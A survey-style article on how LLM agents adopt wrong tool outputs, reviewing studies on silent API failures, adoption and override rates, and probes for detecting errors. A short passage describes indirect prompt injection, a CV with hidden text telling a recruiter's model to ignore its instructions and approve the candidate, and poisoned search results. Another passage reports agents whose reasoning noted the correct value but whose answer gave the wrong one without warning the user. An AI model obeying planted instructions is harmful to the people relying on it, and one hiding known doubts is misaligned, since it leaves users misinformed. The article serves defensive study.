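# Validating tool outputs and prompting agents to doubt them: what helps when a tool returns a wrong result

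## What happens when a tool gives an agent a wrong result?

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it answers or acts. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web search, a database, a calculator or a program that runs code, but some are language models themselves. Tools let the agent look up facts the model never learned and do calculations it would otherwise get wrong, but they can also introduce errors. If a database returns a false number in the usual format, the agent often has nothing to compare it with. Developers have tried to guard against this by warning the agent in its instructions, checking the returned data automatically and consulting a second source. How much any of these can help depends on how the wrong result reaches the agent and what happens to it afterwards.

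### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, the software around the model, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a response with no tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

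The model has no direct access to the tool and receives only its result, as text. In Bolin's example, the record containing that text has a type label, an identifier that matches it to the call, and the output. Nothing in the record indicates whether the output is true.

Each new prompt also begins with the whole of the previous one, until the conversation gets so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A wrong figure from the third call is therefore normally still there at the thirtieth, along with everything the model wrote based on it. Suppose the third call returned a stock level of 400 when the warehouse holds 40. The agent works out a delivery date from 400, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. Each step is correct given the one before. The error can also spread beyond the conversation, since a programming agent's main product is often the code it changes on the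 user's machine.

### Loud and silent errors

A loud error is a failure that the tool reports. For example, according to the *Errors* page of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool that fails can return a result marked "isError: true", which the model reads and can respond to. A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the expected format with no error message.

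Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give examples of a loud failure and a silent one. In the loud failure, an API (the interface through which one program queries another) times out and the user learns of it. In the silent one, an API has 10,000 matching records but returns only the first 1,000 without saying so, and the agent reports on "the records" as if it had them all. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes the same distinction among deliberately injected faults. The agent sees an error message after a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, but not when a number has been shifted by 20 to 60 per cent.

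Silent errors also occur outside test suites. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research APIs requests with slightly wrong filter names, as a careless programmer might. For example, they sent "organism=human" to NCBI, the American biomedical database service, which expects "human[orgn]" inside the search term. For at least one wrong name, ten of the 15 APIs returned HTTP 200, the code for success, with the same count they give when there is no filter. The worst of these counts was 691 times too large. The other five rejected the unknown name with an error, as they should. Some APIs also cut a page of results short without notice, or dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. Counting those faults too, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. Because the researchers made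 these mistakes deliberately, the figure shows how APIs handle such mistakes, not how often agents make them.

Singh and colleagues examined a different set of 15 scientific tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that makes databases available to agents, and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. The API caused 52 of them and the wrapper, the code that translates between the API and the agent, caused another 25, so most failures in this sample began before the agent had read anything. The most common problem was missing data or missing fields. A model had first searched the documentation and bug reports for likely failures, so the count can't be used to estimate how often the tools fail.

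### Where a wrong result comes from, and when it matters

An early framework for such failures came from Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*. The models they tested, on a deliberately broken calculator among other things, belong to the generation of GPT-4 and are history now. The framework has aged better. A tool's output is right, on this account, when three things are right: the input that the model gave it, the context in which it works, and the tool itself. In symbols,

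$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

where $i$, $c$, $t$ and $o$ stand for input, context, tool and output, the starred letters for their ideal versions, $d$ for the distance between actual and ideal, and each $\epsilon$ for the deviation one can tolerate. (In prose Sun and colleagues write "if and only if", which is a little too strong, since two mistakes can cancel out.)

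A tool can return a wrong result because of bad input, bad context or a mistake by the tool itself. The input is bad when, for example, an agent types "15 x 58" into a calculator that expects "15 * 58". The context is bad when a household robot must plan around objects it has not seen yet because they are behind cupboard doors. The tool itself can be wrong even when its input and context are correct. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point to search tools that compile answers from web pages and to sub-agents, which are models that write reports on delegated tasks. Mistakes in the pages or reports reach the agent as plausible results.

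Sun and colleagues expected malformed inputs to be the easy case, because a deterministic tool such as a code interpreter usually returns an error message for them. The API audit by Dip and colleagues partly contradicts this, since most of the APIs accepted a misnamed filter, which is a malformed input, without reporting an error. The three sources of error can also occur together. Dip and colleagues describe an agent that uses the wrong filter name because the API's own documentation gives it wrongly, so bad context leads to a bad input, and the tool hides both problems by accepting it.

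Not every wrong output deserves attention. The tolerance $\epsilon$ marks the point beyond which an error costs something:

$$d(o,o^*)>\epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s(\hat{y}\mid o)<s(\hat{y}\mid o^*)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the agent's final answer or action, and $s$ is its score on the task. A robot whose task involves a tomato will fail if its object detector labels the tomato an apple, but mislabelling the bread would have little or no effect. A defence therefore only has to catch errors that change the outcome, though an agent may not know which those are during the task.

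*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer catalogue, with 36 kinds of exception in agent systems drawn from a review of 55 studies. The coarser scheme makes it easier to identify the repair, and Sun and colleagues build on it by splitting the agent's job into three tasks.

The agent must first detect that the result is wrong, and wrong enough to matter. It must then work out which tool produced the error, if it used several, and whether the fault lay in the input, the context or the tool itself. Finally, it must choose how to recover. It can refine the request by correcting the input or gathering more context, or it can improve the tool or switch to another. The agent's fallback is what it can still do after rejecting a result, and without one it can only give up or guess.

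An agent needs to locate the source of an error to choose a repair that will work. If an API ignores a filter, sending the same request again will return the same wrong count. An explicit error message can be enough for the agent to detect the error, locate its source and choose a repair, because it shows that something failed and often gives the cause. A silent error is hard even to detect, because the agent has only indirect cues: a low confidence score, a conflicting result from a second tool, or answers that vary between attempts.

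### The "Hugging Face platform crisis"

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a running system in which nothing caught such a failure. The system is Wu's personal assistant, built on language models, which has run on a single computer since March 2026 and performs about 40 scheduled jobs. One job processes about 290 notes every night. A model extracts points of interest, a script caches them, and another model call looks for themes that connect them.

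A malformed character in scraped text cut one of these requests off halfway. The software that passes requests to the models rejected it with HTTP 400, the code for a request that a server cannot process. This error was explicit, but the script printed its error messages to the same stream that the next step read as data, so the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The model at the next stage, which had instructions to find signals across different fields, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and all the automated tests passed.

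This was a fixed pipeline, not a model choosing its own calls, but it has the same weak point as an agent loop, because whatever arrives from upstream goes into the prompt as material to build on. The error went unnoticed because it was mixed in with normal output. Wu's most important repair was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate stream. Even a crude filter would probably have caught this error, since the cached lines contained the words "HTTP Error", but a wrong count from a database has no such marker.

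The second task, locating the source, can fail even when the error is obvious. In another incident, the assistant's evening digest failed two days in a row with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a free quota at a backup provider. The provider's reply included this information, but the layers of software it passed through removed everything except the code.

The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks, and Wu documented the full chain of causes for each. In every incident, the system failed for a time while all automated indicators stayed green. These periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In four incidents, the system turned faulty or unlabelled material into confident false output. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people reading its output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. A review of 15 incidents found that the automatic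 checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would fully or largely prevent a repeat of 13 of them.

These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's model, which had also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked the classification. The tests did poorly partly because of how the incidents were selected, since a fault that a test caught in time never became a silent incident. The figures also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. The 70% is evidence that a heavily tested system can still depend on somebody reading what it produces, but other systems should not be expected to show the same rate.

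### False data and planted instructions

A tool result can also do harm through indirect prompt injection, which people often confuse with a wrong result. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The attack works because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data within a prompt.

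*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) distinguishes false data from prompt injection because false data contains no instruction. If a tool returns an inflated sample count, the agent still does what its user asked but gets it wrong. A filter that looks for injected commands will not catch the wrong number. Limiting what an agent may do, which David C recommends as a defence against injection, can reduce the damage from the error but cannot correct it.

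A wrong result can also be deliberate. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes attackers who poison search results with false claims, but no commands, so that an agent believes them. This is the same problem for the agent as an accidental database error, but harder, because an attacker can shape the false claim to get past whatever check is in place.

### Where a defence can act

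A developer can intervene at a few points in the loop. They can use the prompt to warn the agent that tools can return wrong results or to have it verify them, though the agent may then start doubting correct results too. The harness, which sits between the tool and the model, can check the returned data before the model reads it, for example against a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields and data types that a result must have. The agent or the harness can also consult a second source, which requires extra calls and helps only if that source does not share the fault. Other interventions change the model itself. Yang and colleagues tried further training and direct adjustment of a model's internal activity, alongside prompts and reliability labels. A developer can also switch to a stronger model, which may reject the wrong result without help.

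## How often do agents adopt wrong results?

Yang and colleagues measured most directly how often agents adopt wrong results when they have no defence. They ran 14 models with three tools, changed only the part of each tool result that bore on the answer, and counted how often the wrong content ended up in the agent's final answer. Agents adopted plausible errors 68.0% of the time from web search, 40.1% from a sub-agent that summarises documents and 35.5% from a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. Most of the 14 are small or mid-sized models, but four larger ones, which the researchers tried only on search, still adopted about half of the plausible errors.

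### How the researchers corrupted the results

The web-search agents answered 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions labelled by how quickly their answers go out of date. An agent wrote its own queries and got up to five real search results for each. Before the agent saw them, another language model rewrote the relevant passages to support a wrong answer the researchers chose in advance. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, who had left office in 2025. The researchers also tried "11", the correct answer to another question, and "Teslan Fengrave", a made-up name. They altered the results of every search, so an agent that searched again found the same wrong answer and could answer correctly only by trusting its own memory.

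In the sub-agent task, the agent had to summarize three documents without seeing them. It got a five-sentence report on each one. The researchers replaced one headline claim in the report with a false one. The altered report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models, said that this architecture relies on convolution instead of attention. In a second version, the researchers kept the true claims and added a false one.

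The code-executor task consisted of 300 arithmetic problems. The agent wrote a short program, and the harness multiplied every number in its output by a factor that stayed the same for the whole problem:

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{\,d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

Here $o$ is the true output, and $d$ and $s$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The value of $d$ makes the number larger or smaller, and $s$ keeps or reverses its sign. For plausible errors $p$ was between 1 and 100, and for large ones between 101 and 10,000. In one problem, the correct answer is the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With $p=20$ and both $d$ and $s$ positive, the agent sees 8.456 instead. Running the program again gives the same number, but a suspicious agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, since a program that prints 1 would have returned 1.2.

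### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to a corrupted result in which the agent's final answer uses the wrong content. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model answers correctly without the tool. If $E$ is the set of exposed runs, $K$ the runs on items the model can answer unaided, $a$ the final answer and $\tilde a$ the planted one, then

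$$\text{adoption}=\frac{|\{E : a=\tilde a\}|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{override}=\frac{|\{E\cap K : a=\tilde a\}|}{|E\cap K|}$$

One question is which animal first orbited the Earth. The correct answer is Laika, a Soviet dog, but the corrupted search results name Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit. The researchers first put each question to each model three times without a tool, and a model passed if it was right at least twice. All 14 models passed on this question, but several switched to "Albert II" after searching. A run with that answer counts as both an adoption and an override. If the agent answers "Laika" or names a third animal, the run counts as neither but stays in the denominators of both rates. If a model had been right only once in the three attempts, its run would have been included only in the adoption rate.

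These percentages are means over all 14 models. For the "cruder error", web search returns an answer to a different question, the sub-agent's result contains an added false claim, and the code executor returns a number that is wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Plausible error, adoption | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
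| Plausible error, override | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Cruder error, adoption | 12.6 | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| Cruder error, override | 6.6 | 19.9 | 22.7 |

The search and code figures are more reliable than those for the sub-agent. A language model judged which answer each search agent had settled on, and it agreed with human labellers in 197 of 200 sampled runs. Human labellers failed to reach a majority on 29 of 155 summaries, because a short summary can be vague about the disputed point.

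### What gets through

Agents adopted absurd answers such as "11" in about one in eight search runs. They adopted invented names and impossible dates much more often, in 36.9% of runs overall and in 26.8% of runs on questions they could answer unaided. The agents seem to have been better at noticing that an answer was of the wrong kind, such as "11" in place of a name, than at noticing that it was false, as with the invented name "Teslan Fengrave".

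The arithmetic results fit this. Agents adopted 14.7% of the results when the corruption reversed the sign of a plausible error, and 56.3% when it left the sign alone. The size of the error mattered less, with adoption falling from 35.5% for errors of at most a factor of two to 24.5% for errors of up to a hundredfold. The type of calculation also mattered. Agents adopted 13.0% of wrong additions and 57.1% of wrong logarithms, presumably because a wrong logarithm is harder to spot. Yet most of these models can work out the logarithm themselves. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the problems unaided, and then gave the corrupted answer on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve.

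Even when a model had just given the correct answer, it adopted the wrong search result more than half the time. This override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for facts that change fast. The adoption rate differed more, rising from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change fast, which makes sense because a model's memory of a fast-changing fact may well be stale.

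A model that resisted one tool's errors could still adopt another's. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code tool but 67.7% of those from the search tool.

Yang and colleagues also tested some of the models on longer tasks. Override was 47.3% on MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts from the web, and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. It reached 91.9% on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, for which the agent relied on a sub-agent's reading report. The QuALITY figure probably overstates how much knowledge the agents gave up. The questions have four options and the models got only 40.3% right without the report, so some of the answers they "knew" must have been lucky guesses. Random guessing would be right at least twice in three tries on about 16% of questions.

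In another test, agents had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of these tasks when both tools returned correct results, and 20 to 26% when both were corrupted.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models also received the false content in the user's message, as something the user had found or been told, without calling a tool. This made little difference for search results and document summaries. For search results, agents adopted 75.4% of the false content from the tool and 77.4% from the user. For summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 36.7%. For arithmetic, however, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor and 1.8% of those from the user. On problems the models could solve alone, the rates were 39.4% and 0.2%.

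The gap may arise because a model that reads a number in the user's message does the sum itself and finds a different answer. With a code executor, it leaves the sum to a program it wrote and has good reason to think correct, then copies the output. This explanation is likelier than models trusting tools more than people, which should produce the same gap for search and summaries. The code-executor instructions also told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, while those for search and summaries only mentioned that a tool was available. Some of the 40.2% may therefore come from agents following instructions. The experiment can't separate these causes because the conditions differed in both tool access and wording.

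A developer who tests a model by pasting wrong tool outputs into a chat window may see it catch the errors, but the same model may pass on the same errors when it runs as an agent.

### When following the tool is the right policy

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent relies on its tools too much, because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. An agent that looks up today's exchange rate and reports what it finds has done its job, even if the website was wrong.

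The override rate removes the cases where the model had no answer of its own, and so comes closer to misplaced trust. But it relies on a fact the agent lacks, namely which of its own answers are right. Suppose a model is right with probability $q$ when it answers alone, its tool is right with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

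$$\frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q)+q(1-r)}$$

This is above one half whenever $r>q$. If a model is right 55% of the time, roughly the average on FreshQA, and its search tool is right 95% of the time, the model should side with the tool when they disagree. It will be correct in about 94% of such disagreements, but its override rate will be 100%. An agent could do better by separating its reliable answers from its guesses, because $q$ is close to 1 for the orbit of Laika and much lower for last month's football results. In the experiment every result was wrong, so $r$ was zero, but the agent could not have detected this at the outset.

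So the override rate measures how vulnerable an agent is to tool failures, and is weaker evidence of whether its policy is foolish. But even an agent with good reason to trust a search engine should reject "11" as the name of a chancellor. Nor does a tool's reliability excuse an agent that could easily have checked a sum, and reasoning traces show that some agents doubted a result but passed it on anyway.

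### Is a misleading tool worse than none?

Neither rate shows whether the agent would have been better off without the tool. If accuracy drops when the results are wrong, part of the drop is only the loss of the help that correct results gave. Separating this loss from the harm done by wrong results requires a third condition in which the agent gets no evidence.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. Their agent had up to eight steps in which to search a Wikipedia-like collection, look things up on a page, or finish with an answer. They kept the prompt, available actions and step limit the same and varied only whether a search returned the true evidence, misleading evidence or nothing useful. Asking the model the question in a chat would have been a weaker control, because the prompt and procedure would have changed along with the evidence.

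On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 F1 with true evidence, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with misleading evidence. (F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale to 100.) Removing the true evidence accounts for 22.5 points of the 40.1-point drop between true and misleading evidence, and adding the misleading evidence accounts for the other 17.6.

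The control also makes it possible to work out how often a tool can mislead before it becomes a liability. If $C$, $N$ and $M$ are the scores with correct, no and misleading evidence, and the tool misleads on a fraction $f$ of tasks, the agent breaks even at

$$f^{*}=\frac{C-N}{C-M}$$

The last column of the table gives this fraction, calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report. FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. Scores on both are the percentage of correct answers.

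| Model and task | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

A tool that misled agents on a fifth of all tasks would be very bad, so these numbers don't justify taking search away from agents. They do show that an agent that already knows a lot has more to lose from a bad tool. GPT-4o answers over half of HotpotQA's questions correctly from memory, but almost none with a bad tool.

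The calculator row comes from a small pilot with 100 problems. The researchers shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator results, and 14% with the faulty calculator. The effect therefore also occurs outside text retrieval.

All these models date from 2024, and the retrieval scores may partly reflect something other than agents adopting wrong results. In the "shuffled" condition, which produced the 4.7, searches returned unrelated paragraphs from the other pages supplied with the question. Those paragraphs usually don't state a false answer that an agent could adopt. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, and Qwen2.5-7B's 11% on FEVER is worse than guessing among the possible labels would give. It seems that many agents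 kept looking for evidence until they ran out of steps, whereas with no evidence they gave up and answered from memory. Bad results did harm here, but not in the same way as when an agent repeats a false result, such as that Olaf Scholz is chancellor. When the misleading pages were closer to the topic, the score was still only 9.5.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. It removed every document that supported the correct answer from the search results, and all the models tested then did worse than with no search at all. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of questions from memory but only 8.0% with the filtered search, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. This comparison is looser, since answering from memory and running a search loop are different procedures, but it makes it less likely that the collapse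 was specific to 2024 models.

### Whether the truth is still within reach

In both main experiments, the tool was wrong every time the agent called it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a milder fault, in which only the first search returned a misleading page and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1 F1 on HotpotQA, keeping about three quarters of the benefit of a working tool. A single early bad result did limited damage as long as the agent kept searching and found the right evidence.

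Agents don't always keep searching. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRNoise*, wrote 100 research tasks whose answers an agent has to piece together from several records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers then added a single document, such as a short trade-press review, that named the wrong supplier. All the true records remained available. Four models had solved 82 to 96% of the tasks without the extra document. With it, they gave the planted answer on 72.6 to 98.1% of the tasks they had previously solved. The result probably differs from that of the milder fault on HotpotQA because the false document answered the question outright, which left the agent little reason to piece together the true answer.

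*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a lower figure for the same kind of attack. One misleading document raised the average share of false conclusions across six open-source research systems from zero to 54.7%.

Agents also adopt wrong results in data analysis. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) left the source tables intact but changed what the tool reported about them, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. An agent could have found the error by reading the original rows. Success on 118 tasks still fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework, from a baseline of 92 to 99%.

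Dip and colleagues tested three recent frontier models, with no protection, on the silent API faults described earlier. The models reported a wrong count in 59.0 to 89.4% of the affected runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often. A model can't usually give the number of records in a database without the tool, so these figures are closer to rates of adopting a wrong result than of letting it override a correct answer.

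The lowest rate comes from *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, where a wrong tool output overturned a correct initial answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). These were the tools' own errors, not planted ones, and the model could still see the image. The labels are rough, since two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the cases about whether the tool output was correct or verifiable.

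### Wrong results among other faults

In ordinary use, silent errors arrive mixed with timeouts, missing data and irrelevant information. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added all of these, along with confusing user instructions, to existing tests of 24 models. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average across the two kinds of problem, and faulty tools reduced it more than confusing instructions did. GPT-5.2's score on a customer-service test fell from 81% to 72% with confusing instructions and to 61% with faulty tools. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an agent can often guess what a user meant but can't guess the state of a booking system.

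The researchers had tuned the faults to harm a strong model as much as possible while leaving each task solvable, so the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use. They also measured success, not adoption, and an agent could fail a task because it believed a false result or because it never got one. The most destructive faults were those in which the tool failed to run, such as timeouts, which an agent can easily notice but which still leave it without the data.

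## Do agents notice that a result is wrong?

Agents almost always notice an error that the tool reports, but they notice one it doesn't report perhaps half the time, and even then they often use the wrong result. How often agents use wrong results therefore doesn't show whether they missed the error or doubted the result and used it anyway, so researchers have examined what agents write after a wrong result, what they do next and what happens inside the model.

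### Loud and silent faults in the same tasks

Kraishan compared the two kinds of error in 1,920 trials with six models. In each trial a user made several requests, and the agent carried them out with simulated tools for jobs such as managing files, trading shares or booking travel. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use.

In four out of five trials, Kraishan set the harness to inject a single fault, usually early on. Three kinds of fault were loud and one was silent. The silent fault changed a value in what the agent read, by shifting a number, dropping an item from a list or putting the wrong content in a field. It changed nothing else, so if the agent bought shares, the simulated account recorded the purchase correctly and only the reply was wrong. Later calls worked normally, so a suspicious agent could check.

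| Fault | Agent noticed a problem | Task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent error | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults 91.3% of the time overall. These faults need different responses (try again, find another way, rewrite the call), yet agents noticed them almost equally often, which suggests that they were reacting to the error message itself. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but it can spot a wrong value only by comparing it with something else it knows. Kraishan's examples include a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a share symbol that doesn't match the company. A number that is 30% too high but still believable gives no such clue, so the 58.8% rate for wrong values depends a good deal on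 how conspicuous the changes were. That rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

The last row matters too. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. Some of their complaints after a silent error were therefore probably about something else. If these background complaints occur independently of the error, and $x$ is the chance that the agent notices the error itself, then

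$$1-(1-0.268)(1-x)=0.588$$

which gives $x \approx 0.44$. On that assumption, agents noticed fewer than half of the silent errors.

The models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all more than a year old, and today's best models may detect more wrong results. Kraishan looked for an easy improvement and found none. The reasoning versions of these models detected wrong results less often than the ordinary ones, and adding a line to the prompt that asked for a check after each call made no measurable difference.

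### How to tell that an agent has noticed

It is hard to measure whether an agent notices a wrong result, because the agent may not mention it. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models directly whether to accept or reject an output, but an agent in the middle of a task isn't asked this. Kraishan had another language model judge whether the agent treated a result as a problem. The judge read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. In fault-free trials, it judged a call from the middle of the run.

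Kraishan first tried three categories: no reaction, acknowledgement of a problem, and noticing an anomaly but explaining it away. The judge and a human coder agreed too little on these, so Kraishan reduced them to a yes-or-no question. On 92 trials that both had coded, they then agreed 85.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

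Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. Agreement between the judge and the human was therefore 69% of the way from chance to perfect. This is good enough to support a 32-point gap between loud and silent errors, but it would be a poor basis for comparing models that differ only slightly.

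The yes-or-no measure counts an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it as not having noticed. When an agent does remark on an anomaly, the measure also can't reliably show whether the agent took it seriously or explained it away.

### Why noticing did little for recovery

Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the simulated files, accounts and so on ended up exactly as they did when the same model performed the task without a fault. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed a problem and 55.7% when they didn't.

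This comparison is misleading because it mixes different faults. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool but often couldn't finish the task without it. They were worst at noticing silent errors, but those left the simulated environment intact. Within a single type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the factor fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the link therefore seems to exist because some models are better at both noticing faults and finishing tasks.

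The recovery measure also misses much of the harm that silent errors cause. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the task counts as recovered because the account itself has not changed. The measure is noisy too, since two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The weak link between noticing a fault and recovering from it is therefore poor evidence that noticing is useless, but it does show that an agent can notice a fault and still be unable to work around it.

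### Doubting a result and using it anyway

Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to read the last stretch of an agent's reasoning in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible error. Luna looked for any statement that a tool result was wrong, suspicious or in conflict with something else, and noted whether the reasoning contained the correct value. The clearest results come from the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models, whose full reasoning is available.

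| Model and tool | Adopting runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

So in most of the code runs, the model had written down the right number but still gave the wrong one as its answer. On the logarithm problem described earlier, its reasoning would contain both the correct value, 7.047, and the wrong one, 8.456, and it would then answer 8.456.

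The table leaves out every run in which the agent rejected the result, so the 96.0% isn't a general rate of noticing. The label is also broad enough to include remarks about rounding or formatting. Three people checked a sample of the search traces but none of the code traces. In the search sample, the judge had found nearly all the conflicts the three agreed on, but about one in six of its positive labels was wrong. The figures for the correct value are harder to attribute to lenient labeling, though a model can mention a number without treating it as correct.

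A model in this position had some reason to trust the tool's output. The corruption was the same on every call, so a second program would also have returned 8.456, and the model would have had two matching outputs that contradicted its own mental arithmetic. Still, this didn't justify hiding the disagreement from the user.

The analysis has less evidence on the other models. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of the code runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 13.8%, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit a passing doubt. Hardly any of the code runs for the two Gemini models had a readable summary.

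Warnings were rare across all 14 models. In the search and code tasks together, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a corrupted result included a warning that it might be wrong. Two thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without that model the rate was 1.5%. The required format may have discouraged warnings because the agent had to finish with a single short answer, although it could write anything before that.

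### Extra calls and internal signals

Agents can also show doubt through their actions. Nearly every model that Yang and colleagues tested called the code executor more often when its outputs were wrong than when they were right. The number of searches also tended to rise, though less consistently. An extra call is weaker evidence of doubt than a written objection, because an agent may repeat a search to find more detail. In the code task, however, one correct program is enough to solve the problem, so extra runs probably mean that the output looked odd to the agent.

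Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error inside three models: Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, after it had read the code executor's first output and before it wrote anything more. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the activations, to separate correct outputs from corrupted ones. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept the output, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the model was about to reject it.

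The measure of success was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{corrupted}}>s_{\text{correct}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On problems the probes hadn't seen in training, the values were 0.997 for Qwen, 1.000 for Gemma and 0.993 for GPT-OSS.

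So the models' internal states differed between true and false outputs even when their behaviour didn't. That difference isn't enough to conclude that the models had identified the number as false. The researchers had to train the probe on labelled examples, and a model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answer. The corrupted numbers may also have looked unusual in ways unrelated to the right answer, since some were a hundred times too large and multiplication can add decimal places. All the problems were arithmetic, and the wrong name for a chancellor in a search result might produce a much weaker signal. Whether developers can use such signals to change an agent's behaviour is a separate question.

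### Uncertain language and later evidence

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that agents that sound unsure are more careful. They counted expressions of uncertainty in the text around an agent's first search, and for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more hedging was associated with failure.

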